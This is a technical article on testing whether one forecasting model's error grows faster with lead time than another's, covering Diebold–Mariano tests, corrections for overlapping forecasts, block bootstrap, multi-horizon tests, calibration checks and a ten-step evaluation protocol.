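On PEMS08 traffic flow, CSDI's RMSE rose by 26% between 15 and 60 minutes ahead, and TimeGrad's rose by 24%. These averages don't show how much the gap would change with another few weeks of traffic. To estimate that, an analyst needs both models' scores for every time a forecast was issued.

### One number per start date

Models U and V from the earlier comparison of growth scales can serve as an example. Let $L_{U,t}(h)$ be U's loss at lead time $h$ for start date $t$, averaged over all sites. The loss can be squared error or CRPS. The difference between the two models' rises from 15 to 60 minutes is

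$$D_t=\big[L_{U,t}(60)-L_{U,t}(15)\big]-\big[L_{V,t}(60)-L_{V,t}(15)\big].$$

The average of $D_t$ over all start dates, $\bar D$, is positive if U's loss grows more. $D_t$ can be rearranged as the gap between the models' losses at 60 minutes minus the gap at 15 minutes.

In 1995 Diebold and Mariano proposed comparing two forecasters by dividing the average difference between their losses by its standard error. The growth test divides $\bar D$ by its standard error in the same way, so it is a Diebold–Mariano test on a difference of differences. In a large sample, a ratio beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

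The test works for any score that is averaged over cases, such as squared error or CRPS. RMSE doesn't qualify because its square root is taken after averaging, so the analyst should test squared error instead.

To compare relative growth, the analyst first averages each loss over all start dates, giving $\bar L$, and then computes

$$G=\log\frac{\bar L_U(60)}{\bar L_U(15)}-\log\frac{\bar L_V(60)}{\bar L_V(15)} .$$

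Taking ratios for each start date separately would be unwise, because a lucky forecast with almost no error at 15 minutes would produce an enormous ratio. The standard error of $G$ is approximately that of the average of

$$g_t=\frac{L_{U,t}(60)}{\bar L_U(60)}-\frac{L_{U,t}(15)}{\bar L_U(15)}-\frac{L_{V,t}(60)}{\bar L_V(60)}+\frac{L_{V,t}(15)}{\bar L_V(15)} .$$

For U and V, $\bar D=-2.04$ in squared error but $G=0.21$. With enough data, both results would be significant but in opposite directions, so the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

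Differences in ensemble size can also make errors appear to grow at different rates. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters have a true CRPS that rises from 1 to 2, but one issues eight members and the other 50. Under the usual CRPS formula, their scores rise by 1.125 and 1.02, so $\bar D$ is about 0.1 although the forecasters are equally good. The fair CRPS removes this bias. The log-ratio is unaffected here because ensemble size inflates each forecaster's score by the same factor at both lead times, but this may not hold if calibration changes with lead time.

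### Overlapping forecasts and neighbouring sites

The usual standard error assumes that the values of $D_t$ are independent, but many of the same unexpected events affect forecasts issued close together. For example, 60-minute traffic forecasts issued at 8:00 and 8:05 will both miss a crash at 8:30. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (Knüppel, 2015) addresses the same problem in economics, with the example of a forecast of July inflation made in January and one of August inflation made in February. If July's inflation is far above the forecast, August's probably will be too.

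Even with ideal forecasts, errors $k$ steps ahead are generally correlated with those of forecasts started up to $k-1$ steps earlier or later. For hour-ahead forecasts issued every five minutes, $k$ is 12. If the series moves by independent normal steps, two 12-step errors that start $j$ steps apart have a correlation of $1-j/12$, and their squares have a correlation of $(1-j/12)^2$. Adding up the correlations between squares shows that 1,000 consecutive squared errors give an estimate of the mean squared error only as precise as about 125 independent ones would.

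*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) uses 1,307 forecasts of German GDP growth, which cover only about 32 years. In its model of the economy, two forecast errors are independent if the periods between issue and target don't overlap. Errors for the same year form a cluster, and forecasts issued more than a year ahead also link the clusters of neighbouring years.

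The limit of $k-1$ steps applies to ideal forecasts. The difference in loss between two imperfect models can stay correlated for longer, for example if one of them forecasts poorly throughout a wet week.

Loss differences at neighbouring sites are also correlated. If every pair of the 207 sensors in METR-LA had a correlation of 0.1 in their loss differences, the network average would be only as precise as an average over about 10 independent sensors. Treating all 207 as independent would make the standard error almost five times too small. Averaging over sites first avoids this, because the variation of $D_t$ between start dates already includes the effect of correlation between sites. Similarly, subtracting the 15-minute loss from the 60-minute loss for each start date accounts for the correlation between lead times. Neither step accounts for dependence between start dates.

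### A significant result that disappears

Suppose the average difference in growth over 400 start dates is 0.12, and the standard deviation of the individual $D_t$ values is 0.8. The naive standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{400}=0.04$, so $t=3$, which looks like strong evidence.

Now suppose that neighbouring values of $D_t$ have a correlation of 0.6, which falls to $0.6^2$ two dates apart, $0.6^3$ three dates apart, and so on. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

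$$\frac{1+0.6}{1-0.6}=4 .$$

The standard error doubles to 0.08, $t$ falls to 1.5, and the 95% interval widens from [0.04, 0.20] to [−0.04, 0.28]. The new interval includes zero, but it also includes differences more than twice the estimate, so the result is not evidence that the errors grow equally fast. If the average stayed at 0.12, reaching significance would take about 700 start dates.

Using only every fourth start date would not help. The remaining values would be nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.13, but there would be only 100 of them and the standard error would rise to 0.091.

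### Robust variances and block resampling

In practice the analyst has to estimate the dependence from the data. Let $\hat\gamma_j$ be the estimated covariance between values of $D_t$ that are $j$ start dates apart. A common robust estimate, which Newey and West published in 1987, is

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1-\frac{j}{m+1}\Big)\hat\gamma_j ,$$

and the standard error is $\hat\omega/\sqrt T$ for $T$ start dates. The weights shrink with distance because covariances at long distances are hard to estimate.

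The moving-block bootstrap does much the same by resampling. The analyst cuts the record into overlapping blocks of consecutive start dates, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a record of the original length, and recalculates $\bar D$ or $G$. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a distribution that the analyst can use to calculate a confidence interval. The data for both models, all sites and both lead times must stay together for each start date to preserve the pairing.

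Both methods underestimate the uncertainty if they cover too short a stretch. A block of $m+1$ dates gives roughly the same standard error as the formula with $m$ lags. These are the values to expect in the worked example:

| Block length (start dates) | Standard error | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.078 | 1.5 |

Blocks of three dates would still make the result look significant. Blocks of 50 give the estimate closest, on average, to the correct standard error of 0.08, but 400 dates contain only eight separate blocks, so the estimate would vary a lot from one test to another. Blocks of around 20 dates are a reasonable compromise here.

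### Comparing whole error curves

Many papers instead run a Diebold–Mariano test at every lead time. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, two equally good forecasters would show at least one significant difference 46% of the time. Correlation between lead times usually lowers this probability, but not to 5%. According to *Horizon confidence sets* (Fosten and Gutknecht, 2021), ignoring the number of lead times may produce too many false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it becomes too strict with many lead times.

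Testing each lead time separately can also lead to a wrong conclusion about growth, because the loss gap between two models can be significant at one lead time and not at another without having changed significantly. Suppose the gap is 0.15 at 15 minutes and 0.25 at 60 minutes, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the second gap is significant. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the increase of 0.10 also has a standard error of 0.10, so $t$ is 1, which is too small to conclude that one model deteriorates faster.

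Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposed two tests that cover all lead times jointly. The first tests for uniform superiority, meaning a lower expected loss at every lead time. Its statistic is the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics computed at each lead time. The second tests for average superiority by applying the Diebold–Mariano test to a weighted average of the loss differences, so good results at some lead times can offset a poor result at another.

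Neither the uniform test nor the average test compares error growth. If one model's squared error rises from 1 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the first is better both uniformly and on average, but its error grows faster, by 3 rather than 2. The average test compares levels of error because its weights add up to 1, whereas a growth test needs weights that add up to zero, such as −1 at 15 minutes and +1 at 60. Weights that rise linearly from negative to positive would use the whole curve and compare average slopes.

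The uniform test also had a serious flaw, because Quaedvlieg calculated its critical values as if the two forecasters were equally good at every lead time. *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2026) re-examines the test. An earlier version of the paper showed that the hardest case to rule out is a forecaster that is clearly better at every lead time except one, where the two tie.

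For example, if the forecasters tie at two independent lead times, the smaller statistic exceeds a cut-off with 5% probability when each statistic exceeds it with probability $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 22%. If one forecaster is far better at the first lead time and they tie at the second, only the second statistic matters, and a test using that cut-off wrongly finds uniform superiority 22% of the time. With ten independent lead times, the figure would be 74%. Real lead times are correlated, which reduces the problem, but in simulations with 1,000 forecasts, Monschang and colleagues still found that false positives rose steeply with the number of lead times. The correct cut-off for a one-sided 5% test is the ordinary 1.645, regardless of the number of lead times.

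### Recursive and direct forecasts of 170 economic series

Quaedvlieg applied the tests to 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, comparing recursive and direct autoregressions at lead times of 2 to 24 months. Each model used the latest 120 months of data. The average test favoured recursive forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series, depending on how many past values the models used. Direct forecasts mostly won no more often than expected by chance.

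The uniform test favoured recursive forecasts for about 20% of the series, but that result depends on the faulty critical values. Monschang and colleagues rechecked four series that Quaedvlieg discussed in detail. With the correct values, only two of the four still had significant results, and only when the test covered a single lead time of two months. The average test does not have this flaw, because its hypothesis concerns a single number.

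These data can also be used to test error growth, although Quaedvlieg did not present them that way. Recursive and direct forecasts are identical one month ahead, so the difference in growth between 1 and 24 months equals the difference in loss at 24 months. By the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test, recursive forecasts had significantly lower squared error at 24 months for about 30% of the series, or about 60% when the models used 12 past values. The squared error of the direct forecasts therefore grew significantly faster for those series. Estimation error is a likely reason, since a 120-month window contains fewer than 100 examples for fitting a 24-month forecast.

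The choice of lead time made a large difference. With four past values, the share of significant results was almost 50% at 19 months but closer to 30% at 20 months. An analyst who chose the lead time after seeing the results could report either figure.

Loss gaps usually become noisier as lead time grows, so the longest lead time is not necessarily the best choice. In one of Quaedvlieg's simulations, the true gap stayed constant across lead times while the noise around it increased, and extending the uniform test from one lead time to 20 cut its detection rate by more than half.

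### Calibration at longer lead times

Overlap between forecasts also affects calibration tests. Ordinary tests for a flat PIT histogram assume independent values. If several overlapping forecasts miss the same crash, their PIT values will all be extreme, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can fail the test. Rank histograms have the same problem. *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) gives a test whose large-sample distribution is the same for all forecasting systems that forecast only one step ahead.

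Knüppel criticized three existing approaches for longer lead times. One needs new critical values for every dataset, which takes a lot of computing. Another uses only skewness and kurtosis, so it can miss a wrong mean or variance. The third assumes that the dependence follows a first-order autoregression, which is generally untrue even for ideal multi-step forecasts.

Knüppel's own test rescales each PIT value $u$ to

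$$y=\sqrt{12}\,\big(u-\tfrac12\big),$$

which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The averages of $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and $y^4$ should then be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. The test combines the deviations from these targets into one statistic, using a robust estimate of their variances and covariances, and compares it with a standard chi-squared distribution. With few forecasts, it is better to use only the first one or two averages.

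The average of $y$ reveals bias, and the average of $y^2$ reveals a wrong spread. For unbiased normal forecasts with errors of standard deviation $s$ and stated spread $\sigma$, the expected value of $y^2$ is

$$\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is 1.77 if the spread is half what it should be and 0.38 if it is double. Suppose 400 forecasts give an average of 1.12, which corresponds to a spread about 10% too narrow. Under independence the standard error is 0.045 and the deviation is highly significant ($z=2.7$). If $y^2$ has the same autocorrelation as $D_t$ did in the worked example, the standard error doubles and $z$ falls to 1.3.

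The analyst can use the same idea to test whether calibration changes with lead time. For each start date, the analyst subtracts $y^2$ at the short lead time from $y^2$ at the long one, then tests whether the average difference is zero, again with a robust standard error. Under normality, a positive average means that the spread grows more slowly than the errors.

### A protocol

A fair test of error growth depends as much on matching the forecasts' setups as on the statistics. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran 50-member ensembles from three AI models on a common 1° grid, started them all from the ERA5 weather analysis, and scored them against ERA5 for up to 10 days. This makes the AI models comparable with one another, but the study's physics-based ensemble came from an archive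 and started from a different analysis. Scoring it against ERA5 therefore raises its measured error at short lead times, which would make its error appear to grow more slowly.

Matching can also fail when each lead time always falls at the same time of day. Ziel and Weron (2018), in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, describe earlier work in which models that treat prices as one hourly series generally did better in the first half of the day, while models with a separate equation for each hour did better in the second half. Error accumulation in recursive forecasts could explain this, but so could the time of day. When every forecast starts at midnight, the 20-hour lead time always falls in the evening, which may itself suit one kind of model better.

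The steps below apply to a comparison of two forecasters.

1. Choose the score, the growth scale and the two lead times before looking at the results. Pick a long lead time at which the forecasts still have some skill.
2. Use the same start dates, targets and reference data for both forecasters. Make sure that the short and long lead times cover the same mix of hours and seasons.
3. Do not select start dates by their outcomes. In a simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), a forecaster with a large constant bias had a lower squared error than a perfectly informed one when the test included only the highest 5% or so of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). Over all outcomes, its error was ten times as large. To study storms, select dates on which the information available at the start pointed to one.
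4. Keep the ensemble size fixed across forecasters and lead times, and use the fair CRPS if the members are independent draws.
5. Keep the trained models fixed during the test, or retrain them on a window of constant length. Quaedvlieg notes that the theory behind these tests does not cover a training window that keeps growing.
6. Average the loss over sites and calculate one value of $D_t$ for each start date, or the four average losses for $G$.
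7. Plot the autocorrelation of $D_t$, or of $g_t$ for relative growth. Resample blocks at least as long as the overlap between forecasts, then check whether doubling the block length changes the interval much.
8. Report both forecasters' losses at both lead times, with 95% intervals for each one's growth and for the difference. Base the conclusion on the interval for the difference, since two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.
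9. Test calibration at both lead times with a method that allows for serial dependence.
10. If possible, repeat the comparison with several training runs of each model. Resampling start dates leaves out the variation between runs.
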